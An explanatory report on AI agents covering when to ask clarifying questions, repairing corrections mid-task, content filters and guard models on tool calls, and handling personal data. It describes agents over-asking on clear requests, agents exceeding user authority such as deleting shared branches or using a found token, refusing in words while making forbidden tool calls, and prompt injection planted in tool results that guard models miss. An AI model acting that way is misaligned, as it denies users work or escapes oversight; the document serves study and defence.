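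Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found that prompting was not enough. The models they prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng then trained one model with two rewards, one for when it asks and another for how it asks.

Deng and colleagues trained a model to choose questions by information gain. Calculating this exactly would require considering every goal a user might have, so they used an approximation that relies on knowing the user's true goal during training. The reward depends on how much more probable the model considers that goal after the user answers. The model earns zero if it asks nothing. The simulated user gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise a vague question could earn a high reward.

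Adding the trained model to τ-bench agents as a separate questioner raised success by 3.7% across five agents and lengthened conversations by only 0.3 steps. In a smaller comparison, the untrained questioner intervened 4.2 times per task, and success fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it intervened 1.3 times per task, and success reached 17.8%. Training it to write questions that another model rated highly reduced success to 13.2%, so highly rated questions do not necessarily help agents complete tasks.

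*CLEAT* trains an agent by measuring how much its questions improve the result. At one point in a practice conversation, the system lists details it could ask about and plays out the rest of the conversation five times with the same simulated user. In two runs the agent carries on without asking, and in the other three it first asks about one of the details. A question's value is the average result with it minus the average result without it. A small second model, the controller, learns to predict this value. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero. The agent and the controller train together, because a question's value changes as the agent gets better at using answers.

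On IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and clear instructions, *CLEAT*'s trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so judgement accuracy, which also counts whether the agent went ahead when the instruction was clear, is more informative. The trained agent's judgement accuracy was 83.95%, compared with 65.74% for the same model without training and 77.47% for the best competing method. The system's developers reported these results themselves, using a small model (Qwen3-4B) and simulated users. The method also doesn't penalise questions unless the benchmark does, so a shop would have to add its own penalty for trying the customer's patience.

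### Do questions annoy people?

People use agents to save time and may not want to answer questions. The cost rule already allows for this, because *c* includes annoyance. In the shop example, *c* would have to exceed 6 before guessing became the better choice. But needless questions annoy users without any benefit, and there is good evidence that agents ask them.

Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of requests that matched exactly one record, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23%. An instruction to ask when a description fits several records cut the earlier agents' rate of acting on a counted second match from 54% to 9%. But with that instruction, 16 of the 36 agents acted on at most a quarter of the clear requests. Stoisser and colleagues similarly found that prompts encouraging questions made the agents ask about clear tasks, while prompts discouraging questions made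 them guess silently.

Agents are also poor at telling which questions matter. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similar facts that would not. One remedy for programming tasks is *CONTRA* (2026), which keeps a question only if different answers would change what the program does.

A simpler remedy is to limit the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks and scored the burden of each question, with higher scores for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. A limit of one to three questions per task cut the total burden by 36–73% but also cut the agents' reward by 6–14%. Checking each new question against the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13% with little loss of reward. A human-validated model judged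 the questions, so these figures estimate the burden on users without measuring their actual annoyance. A fixed limit could also block the one question that would have prevented an irreversible mistake.

An agent can also reduce the delay caused by asking if it does the work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits. In a test from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent has to choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that can deliver in time, but it hasn't been told the deadline. It can still identify each supplier's current quote and calculate the full costs, leaving only the final choice until it gets the answer.

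## How is a misunderstanding repaired once work has begun?

An agent repairs a misunderstanding by replacing the wrong detail and then redoing or undoing whatever depended on it. Suppose a user tells a banking assistant "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No, 40". If the money hasn't gone out, the assistant has to change the amount and recheck a few steps. Changing the amount after the transfer doesn't bring back the 50 euros. In tests from 2026, agents sometimes acknowledged a correction but continued with work based on the old request.

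### How people repair a conversation

Researchers who study recordings of ordinary talk call this repair. The classic account, *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), covers problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. Schegloff explains in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation* that the three avoided the word "correction" because the trouble need not involve an error. A speaker who says "Robert" to a listener who knows two Roberts has made no mistake, but the listener can't tell which one the speaker means.

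A repair has three parts. The trouble source is whatever caused the problem, the initiation signals that there is one, and the completion resolves it. In the bank example, "50" is the trouble source, "no" initiates the repair and "40" completes it. Either party can notice the problem and either can supply the fix:

| | The user supplies the fix | The agent supplies the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices | "Send 50, no, 40 euros" | The user says "send it to, what's his name", and the agent offers "Robert?" |
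| The agent notices | The agent asks "Which Robert?" and the user answers | The agent says "You mean 40, the amount on his invoice" |

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks found that speakers mostly repair their own words. They called this a preference, meaning a feature of how conversation is organised rather than something speakers want. Agents have good reason to let users correct their own requests in the same way, since users know best what they meant.

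Sometimes the listener doesn't notice anything wrong. If the agent has the wrong Robert in mind, the user can only find out from its reply, such as "I'll send 50 euros to Robert Klein". The user's next turn is the first chance to say "No, Robert Meyer". Conversation analysts call this third-position repair, and Schegloff described it in a 1992 paper, *Repair After Next Turn*. It works only if the reply shows how the listener understood the request, so a reply like "Certainly, one moment" wouldn't let the user catch the mistake.

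An agent may respond to a request with a tool call, which complicates repair. If it pays first and then writes "I've sent 50 euros to Robert Klein", the user discovers the misunderstanding from the reply, as in ordinary conversation, but the money has already been sent.

### Correcting a stored value

Rasa makes software for building customer-service assistants, and *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes its system for repairing misunderstandings during a task. A developer writes each task as a fixed list of steps, called a flow. The simplest money-transfer flow collects a recipient and then an amount, stores each in a named slot, and starts the transfer. A language model translates each user message into a few commands, such as starting a flow or setting a slot, and ordinary code carries them out.

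With such a system, "No, 40" requires five steps:

1. **Recognise a correction.** On its own, the message could also refuse the transfer or request a second one. The model sees the conversation and the active flow, so it can produce a command that sets `amount` to 40. In an example from the paper, a user says they meant $45 and also asks for their balance. The model produces one command to change the amount and another to start the balance check.
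2. **Overwrite the old value.** Rasa does this with a ready-made flow, `pattern_correction`. Developers can make it ask the user before it changes anything, as Rasa's *Customizing Patterns* explains.
3. **Find the steps that used the old value.** A fee calculated on 50 euros is now out of date. Rasa's pattern has fields for the corrected slots and for the flow and step to go back to, according to documentation quoted in a forum post, *Confused on pattern_correction*.
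4. **Cancel what is pending.** If the agent has asked the user to approve a payment of 50 euros, that question has to lapse. Otherwise a late "yes" could approve the amount the user has just rejected.
5. **Confirm the new state.** In the forum post's example, the assistant is waiting for a final yes when the user changes the recipient from Joe to John. It reports the change and asks the whole question again with John's name in it.

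Because the correction pattern is separate from the transfer flow, developers don't have to anticipate every change of mind in every task. Rasa's reference documentation lists similar patterns for cancellations, interruptions, clarifications and handoffs to a person. If the user asks for their balance halfway through a transfer, the system puts the balance flow on top of a stack, runs it and then returns to the transfer. The model's commands can't rewrite a flow's steps, which limits what a manipulated model can do. But the model can still set a slot to the wrong value.

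The first step can also fail in the opposite way, when the software wrongly treats a new request as part of the old one. A developer building a robot assistant described such a case on Rasa's forum, in *How to deal with flow interruptions*. The user said "move the brush", and the assistant asked where to. The user then asked it to move a can from the kitchen to the dining room. The assistant said it was moving the brush to the dining room table, and only then changed the stored object from the brush to the can.

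A correction can also arrive too late for this mechanism to work. By default, Rasa clears the values a flow has collected when the flow ends, so if "No, 40" comes a minute after the transfer, there is no stored amount to correct. An assistant that treats the message as a new transfer would send Robert another 40 euros, for a total of 90.

Corrections are harder to time in speech. Rasa has a beta feature that lets users interrupt a voice assistant. By default, three or more words count as an interruption. Anything shorter, including "No, forty", goes to a small model that estimates whether the user is only acknowledging what the assistant said, as with "mhm". If that model fails or takes longer than 200 milliseconds, Rasa records the words but doesn't act on them. When a user interrupts an action that is streaming its spoken response, the audio stops at once, but the action runs to its end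 and Rasa still applies the results. Developers can have the action check for an interruption and skip its remaining side effects.

### Should the agent accept the correction?

Software can repair a misunderstanding only if the model changes its answer. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested how readily models do this in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* They gave five models 5,111 maths word problems, about half of them unanswerable, and challenged each reply in three separate ways. One challenge asked "Are you sure?", another repeated the model's answer and asked if it was correct, and the third suggested that the answer should be 36, which was never right.

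The models failed in different ways. On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers but also about 72% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek-R1 model corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers but abandoned 31–43% of its correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but on the unanswerable ones it often accepted the suggested answer, responding "36" in 1,127 cases.

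These models are all from before 2026, and some of the groups are small. GPT-4o got 97% of the solvable problems right at the first attempt, so its 72% comes from about 75 wrong answers. The study also doesn't show how the same models would respond to "No, 40", because the user decides how much to send to Robert, whereas the answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on the user.

That difference suggests that an agent should give way when users correct what they want, and check when they dispute a fact it can look up. It should accept "No, 40", but check the account when told "No, my balance is 4,000 euros". An agent that generally stands firm or generally yields will get one of these cases wrong. Some corrections also affect what the user is allowed to do. A customer who "corrects" the email address on an account still has to prove that the account is theirs.

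### When the action has already run

Zhai and colleagues try to work out what is unavoidably lost when a correction comes late. Besides the reversible, compensable and irreversible actions described earlier, their theory has a fourth class for actions that only read data, such as a database query. They call these idempotent, which is confusing because the word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. Setting a standing order to 40 euros is idempotent in that sense and would satisfy the paper's formula, but it changes the account. The class makes sense only under the paper's verbal definition, which says that the action leaves the outside world unchanged.

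Their central proposition is the formal version of the earlier claim that a compensable action leaves a cost no algorithm can avoid. Under the same proposition, the agent can't fully satisfy the revised request if an irreversible action conflicts with it.

Both results rely on assumptions that the paper's definitions don't contain, although the proof presents them as following directly from those definitions. The formal definition of a compensable action requires another action that leaves things in an acceptable state, but it doesn't require that other action to cost anything. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday could fit the definition. The paper also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is prohibitively expensive, even if it is still possible.

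The paper also predicts the number of costly actions in a task from the share of available tools that are costly, and this prediction could be wrong. If one tool in four sends money and the others only read, it implies that a run of 12 steps should include at least three payments on average. But an agent may well look things up 11 times and pay once, because having a tool available doesn't determine how often the agent uses it.

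The revision procedure is more useful. When a correction arrives, the system:

1. goes through the past actions in order and asks a model whether each compensable or irreversible one still fits the revised request;
2. stops at the earliest conflict, then reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it, with a separate fallback for irreversible actions;
3. cuts the model's context back to just before the conflict and has it plan again from there.

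Suppose the agent has looked up Robert's account, emailed him that 50 euros are on the way, sent the money and booked a table for dinner with him. The user then says "No, 40". The system keeps the lookup because it came before the email, the first action that conflicts with the correction. It sends Robert a corrected email and tries to recover the payment. It also cancels the dinner booking, although it had nothing to do with the amount.

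Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the point that takes the least effort to go back to, assuming that going back further always takes more effort. The proof only compares points to go back to, so it doesn't rule out an easier repair that fixes the email and the payment and leaves the table alone. The procedure as published also undoes the oldest action first, while a saga normally starts with the newest. Undoing the oldest action first can fail when a later action depends on an earlier one, as when an agent has created a folder and then put files in it.

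*StreamBench*, built to test the procedure, simulates three tasks: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Each run included a revision that contradicted something the agent had already done, such as a change from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the proposal had gone out. A model scored the outcomes from 1 to 5.

| Response to the revision | Quality, DeepSeek-V3 | Finished steps discarded, DeepSeek-V3 | Quality, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
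|---|---|---|---|
| None needed: the agent had the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 3.74 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.4 | 2.48 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 | 2.07 |
| Add the revision to the prompt and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 1.88 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 2.08 |

With DeepSeek-V3, the procedure did about as well as a full restart and discarded far less work, partly because the revision always arrived right after the first action that was hard to undo. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ignoring the user scored as well as the procedure, and restarting scored better than either.

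The advantage over telling the model about the change is also uncertain. When the DeepSeek results are split by the four mixes of tools, adding the revision to the prompt did equally well in two, better in one and worse in one. The scores for adding it to the prompt ranged from 2.78 to 3.70, so they can't average to the 2.78 in the main results unless almost every run came from the lowest-scoring mix. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the 0.29-point lead is weak evidence.

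The type of revision probably matters more. When the user added a requirement, such as inviting another team, telling the model worked about as well as going back (3.63 against 3.60). When the user imposed a limit, such as a maximum budget, telling the model scored lower than going back (1.92 against 2.72). The model can often add to finished work, but that work may already break a new limit.

### Changes in the middle of a web task

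*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on InterruptBench, a benchmark built from 165 human-checked tasks on working copies of an online shop, a forum, a map and other sites. A model rewrote each task so that the first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, then wrote a follow-up message (an addition, a revision or a retraction) that restored the original meaning. The researchers first ran each agent on the faulty request to see how many actions it took, then replayed the run and inserted the follow-up 60% of the way through.

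The table shows the share of tasks that met the user's final request, first without the follow-up and then with it. These shares are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
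| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

The agents clearly used the follow-up messages, and most of the successes came within about ten actions. The study doesn't report how the agents did when given the correct request from the start, so it is harder to judge how well they coped with being interrupted. If Opus 4.5 would have completed 55% of the tasks without the interruption, then the interruption did not lower its success rate. The follow-ups also left earlier progress valid, so the benchmark tests whether agents can change course but mostly doesn't test whether they can undo harm.

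In one failed run, an agent did not complete the repair. It was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated before it answered. This is the third step of the bank example, finding what the old value had already affected.

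Repeated corrections helped some models more than others. In a separate test where the first request needed three follow-ups, Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no follow-ups to 21% after one, 36% after two and 42% after three. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 21% after two and did not improve with the third.

### Finding the way back to the task

After a correction, the agent still has to resume at the right step. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi et al., 2026) tests this with voice agents. It uses 45 generated customer-service conversations in which the agent follows a fixed procedure, with 428 interruptions placed in the middle of the agent's sentences. In one conversation, the agent is reading back an email address before sending a summary, and the user says that the address has no hyphen. A good reply accepts the new address and also says that the summary is on its way, which a poor reply leaves out.

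Each of 27 model configurations wrote the next reply, and a judge model scored it in two ways. Task fulfilment is the share of replies that the judge preferred to GPT-4o Audio's for moving the task forward. Recovery quality is the share that met every criterion for that kind of interruption. GPT Realtime 2 scored highest on task fulfilment, at 73%, but 62% on recovery quality, so an agent can move the task forward and still handle the interruption badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on recovery quality, at 70%, and 59% on task fulfilment.

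The OpenAI and Google models passed between 52% and 76% of the time on corrections. Only 25 of the 428 interruptions were corrections, so most of these figures are uncertain by about plus or minus 15 percentage points, which is too much to rank the models. The human raters agreed with each other only moderately often, and the judge agreed with them about as often. The test scores only one reply, so a model can pass by replying that it has changed the address, even if it would not go on to change the record.

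The models had more trouble with "mm-hm". The user hasn't asked for anything, so the agent should carry on from the word where it stopped. OpenAI's models did this in at most 31% of cases. Some started the sentence again, and others thanked the user for following along. The Gemini 2.5 models carried on correctly in 62–68% of cases, but the newer Gemini 3 models did so in only 13–32%. Almost all the models also got worse at moving the task forward as the conversation grew longer, so a correction late in a call is more likely to disrupt the task than one near the start.

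## How do content filters work, and how often are they wrong?

A content filter classifies text as allowed or not before it goes any further. In an agent, that text can be the user's message, the arguments of a tool call, a tool's result or the final reply. The makers of the best filters report false alarms on well under 1% of ordinary traffic. Miss rates vary far more. In one 2026 test, a guard model caught 85% of dangerous tool calls when the user had asked for something harmful, but only 2% when the harmful instruction was hidden in a tool's result.

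### Four texts to inspect

Products for building agents commonly include a filter for each of the four texts. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio*, for example, lists a separate point for each text where a filter can block it or mask part of it.

A filter on the user's message can stop a forbidden request before the agent acts on it, but it can't catch harm that isn't in the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The request was harmless, and a final reply saying the old branches were gone would look harmless too. Only the arguments of the tool call showed what the agent was about to delete.

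Prompt injection usually enters through tool results. If a web page contains instructions to upload the user's passwords, a filter on tool arguments may still catch the upload. But if the instructions are only to recommend a certain product, there may be no suspicious call to catch, so a filter has to inspect the page itself. Claude Code scans tool results before the model reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent.

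The model can introduce harmful content in its final reply that doesn't appear in any tool call, such as an insult or a promise the shop can't keep. Personal data can appear in any of the four texts.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

The simplest filters look for a pattern in text. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a rule searches a tool call for "sk-", the start of an OpenAI secret key. If the rule finds it, the harness skips the call and tells the model to remove the secret. The rule runs almost instantly, but it misses keys that start differently, and it would block an email about a "risk-free" trial because "risk-free" contains "sk-". A longer pattern would prevent that false alarm, but pattern matching can't recognise what a sentence means.

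A trained guard model learns from labelled examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version that assesses a finished reply and another that labels each token (a word or part of a word) as it appears. The labels are "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", and the developer's program determines whether to interrupt the conversation.

A filter can check text as the model writes it without slowing the reply much. *SentGuard* (2026) checks about ten tokens at a time, and each check takes 36 milliseconds, so stopping to wait for 16 checks adds 576 milliseconds. If the filter checks one chunk while the main model writes the next, the user mostly waits only for the last check. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks after every token, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or 1.2 seconds over a 512-token reply.

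Other guard models read a written policy at run time, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI released two of these and reported its own tests of them in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). When the larger model had to apply several policies to each text, it got every label right for 46.3% of the texts. This measure is strict, because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. On two sets of moderation examples, the model's F1 scores, which balance missed harm against false alarms, were 82.9% and 79.3%.

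OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model that reads a policy each time, and that such a model takes a lot of time and computing. With a similar internal model, the company uses small classifiers to select what the model should check, or lets the check run while the user carries on. Letting the user carry on may be acceptable for a chat reply, but a payment check has to finish before the money is sent.

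The cheapest way to judge meaning is to reuse the main model's own computation. As a model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns those numbers into a score:

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Training sets *w* and *b* from labelled examples. The function σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe raises an alarm if the value is above a threshold. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has to compute *x* anyway.

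The hard part of building a probe is combining the scores of many tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted their scores. Probes that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed fewer than 2% of these attacks but raised false alarms on 2% to 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers selected a probe that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

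The table compares that probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
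| Missed attacks that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Neither is better overall, and both wrongly flag harmless questions about security much more often than ordinary requests. A security team would therefore get many more false alarms than the 0.7% suggests. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by using the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sending the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini, though the margins of error overlap.

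Anthropic uses a similar cascade against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a guard model. The final score combines the results from both. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

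Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this refusal rate with 0.38% for the company's first system, and puts the extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7%. The new design does save computing, but it probably doesn't explain most of the fall in refusals, because the older design refused only 0.073% of queries when Cunningham and colleagues set it up again for comparison. People who disguise their requests can still sometimes get past any of these filters.

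### Guard models on tool calls

A filter that works well on chat can fail on tool calls. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used recorded agent runs to test how well guard models judge each tool call before it runs. In the AgentHarm runs, users make harmful requests, while in the AgentDojo runs, the user's request is harmless but an attacker has planted instructions in the data the agent reads. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and case counts.

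| Guard model | AgentHarm: caught | AgentHarm: false alarms | AgentDojo: caught | AgentDojo: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 85% | 31% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 18% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 46% | 89% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard caught 6 of the 352 unsafe calls in AgentDojo. It was trained to recognise harmful content, and a call that transfers money to an account contains nothing offensive or dangerous. Whether the transfer is safe depends on whether the instruction came from the user or from a stranger's email. GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls but also flagged most of the safe ones.

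TS-Guard, the researchers' own model, examines each call along with the user's request and the earlier steps. It checks whether the request is harmful and whether the call is connected to a planted instruction, then rates the call. The added context clearly helps, but the researchers also trained TS-Guard for this task, unlike the general-purpose models. Even so, it flagged nearly half of the safe calls in AgentHarm. Many of those false alarms may do little harm, since they occur while the agent is working on a harmful request.

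Claude Code's auto mode uses a guard model on real work. The guard, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, receives a written set of rules, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the guard that a dangerous call is fine, and the tool results, which might contain planted instructions. But without this information, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the guard can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

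The guard works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, it then reasons about the same call at length. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and both stages together flagged 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

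In most of the misses the company examined, the guard had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Underspecified requests like this make agents guess, and a guard model that reads the same request may guess too.

Later results depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the guard blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. The guard also missed 12% of synthetic attacks written by the safety firm Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test with 128 scenarios, where the results were much worse. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the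 agent's authority and blocked 20% of the legitimate ones. Even among the kinds of action that Claude Code sends to the guard, 70% of the excessive ones got through. The scenarios varied how much an action would affect and how risky it was, so the test probably contained many more borderline cases than ordinary work does. The higher miss rate still matters for developers who give agents vague instructions on shared systems.

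### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A filter that checks only the final reply can miss forbidden tool calls when that reply is a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and pressed them to do things the rules forbade. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, but in the same run it had called tools to query clinical data and export a document, both with forbidden arguments.

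The experiment covered 17,420 runs. Even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, 219 runs combined a refusal in the text with a forbidden tool call. Those were about 5% of the runs with these instructions in which the researchers pressed for something forbidden. GPT-5.2 had the worst result. When its instructions encouraged it to use tools freely, 211 of its 266 refusals (79.3%) accompanied a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same instructions, the figure was 7.2%.

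Some of these runs are less alarming than they sound, because the tool calls come before the final reply. A model may have fetched the data, noticed what it was and then declined to show it. By definition, none of the 219 replies contained the personal data that the researchers had planted. The tools were also fakes that returned everything, and the scoring flagged 3.8% of runs in which the request was legitimate. But if the forbidden call had deleted a record or sent a payment, refusing afterwards would not have reversed it.

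Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the words. Their results give only limited support for this, because the cautious instructions also improved the tool calls of all six models. The share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%.

They also tested rules in code that blocked forbidden calls. Under neutral instructions, these rules reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but didn't make the models less likely to attempt a forbidden call. The scoring made this second result almost inevitable, because a model usually learned about the block only when a forbidden call failed, and by then the run already counted as an attempt.

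### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged messages, about 9%, are harmful.

Catching more harmful messages would barely change this, because when harm is rare, whether people can trust an alarm depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. A filter that caught all 100 harmful messages would still be right in only 9% of its alarms. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.05% and detection stayed at 95%, there would be about 50 false alarms, and 66% of all alarms would be real.

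Agents have a further problem because a filter on tool calls runs many times in one task. If each harmless call has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 calls is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

About a quarter of harmless tasks would therefore be interrupted. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate measured for Claude Code, 11% would be interrupted, and at the 7% rate TS-Guard had on AgentDojo, about 90% would be.

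The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A guard that misjudges one command will probably misjudge a similar command later in the same task. This doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it concentrates them in fewer tasks, which are interrupted repeatedly.

### Wiring a filter into the loop

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, checks the user's message in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools when a check fails, so it could, for example, cancel an order before the check flags the message. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the check to finish.

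The kit's checks on the user's message run only for the first agent in a chain, and its checks on the final reply run only for the last. Checks attached to a tool run before and after every call to that tool. But they cover only functions that the developer has wrapped in the kit's own format, not OpenAI's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer. These built-in tools are some of the tools most able to do damage, so a developer who uses them needs another safeguard.

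*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs three checks at once before each tool step, so the agent waits only for the slowest. The checks look for bad arguments, redundant calls and required tools that the agent has skipped. A filter that inspects one call at a time can't detect a skipped tool, because there is no call to inspect.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit that lets developers write such checks as rules called rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes five kinds. Input rails can reject or alter the user's message, for instance by masking sensitive data. Dialog rails steer the conversation, retrieval rails handle retrieved information, execution rails manage actions such as tool calls, and output rails check the reply. According to NVIDIA, developers can use the toolkit to stop a model from discussing politics or make it follow a set sequence of steps.

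Pinecone's *NeMo Guardrails* shows how a developer writes the settings in one file and the conversation rules in another, with the rules in a small language called Colang. Dialog rails act on a standard label for what a message means, such as "ask for refund", rather than on the user's exact words. A shop could have a rule that this label always leads to an identity check, however the customer phrases the request. The rule is fixed, but a model normally assigns the label, so the conversation can still go wrong if the label is wrong.

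If a filter produces a score, the developer also has to set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by weighting each kind of error. Because attacks are rare, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They also counted it 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. A filter on payments might reasonably use very different weights, since each miss costs money.

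When the filter raises an alarm, the harness can refuse, rewrite, retry or escalate. Refusing ends the run, which is safe but wastes the work if the alarm was false. Rewriting suits text with one removable problem, such as a stray password. To allow a retry, the harness skips the call and tells the agent why, so the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. Mou and colleagues found that such feedback from TS-Guard cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised completion of harmless tasks by about 10% when agents were under attack.

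Retries also give a misguided agent more chances to get something past the filter. In Claude Code, a blocked agent can try another route, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person must decide what happens next. If no one is available, the program ends the session. If a filter misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts three such actions has a 43% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83³).

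A filter can also crash or time out without returning a verdict. OpenAI's guardrails library handles this separately from a violation, with a setting that raises an error when a check fails to run. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to block the action if the review is late or unavailable.

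## How is personal data kept from the wrong recipient?

A harness can search a text for personal data before a model or an outside tool receives it, then block the text, mask the data or replace it with placeholders. This catches most names and numbers, but the detector is more likely to miss one in a long document. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) found that the best existing tool for UK English left at least one complete piece of personal data visible in 58% of test documents. Detection also doesn't determine who should receive the data, since a courier needs the customer's home address but a service that translates the shop's emails doesn't.

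### Personal data and secrets

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being, not a company. The word "identifiable" makes the definition wide, because a name identifies someone directly but an IP address or a licence plate can also identify them indirectly, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data (Article 4(1) GDPR)* explains. The US standards agency NIST also includes any information "linked or linkable" to a person, such as medical or employment records, according to Route Fifty's *Guidelines take stab at guarding personal information* (2010).

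Secrets such as passwords and access keys pose a different problem from personal data. They may not reveal who anyone is, but whoever holds one can act as its owner, as the agent did with the token it found at PocketOS. A model sometimes has to work with a customer's name, but it almost never has to read a password, because the harness can hold the password and add it to a request after the model has chosen the tool. The owner of a leaked key can also replace it within minutes, which is impossible with a date of birth.

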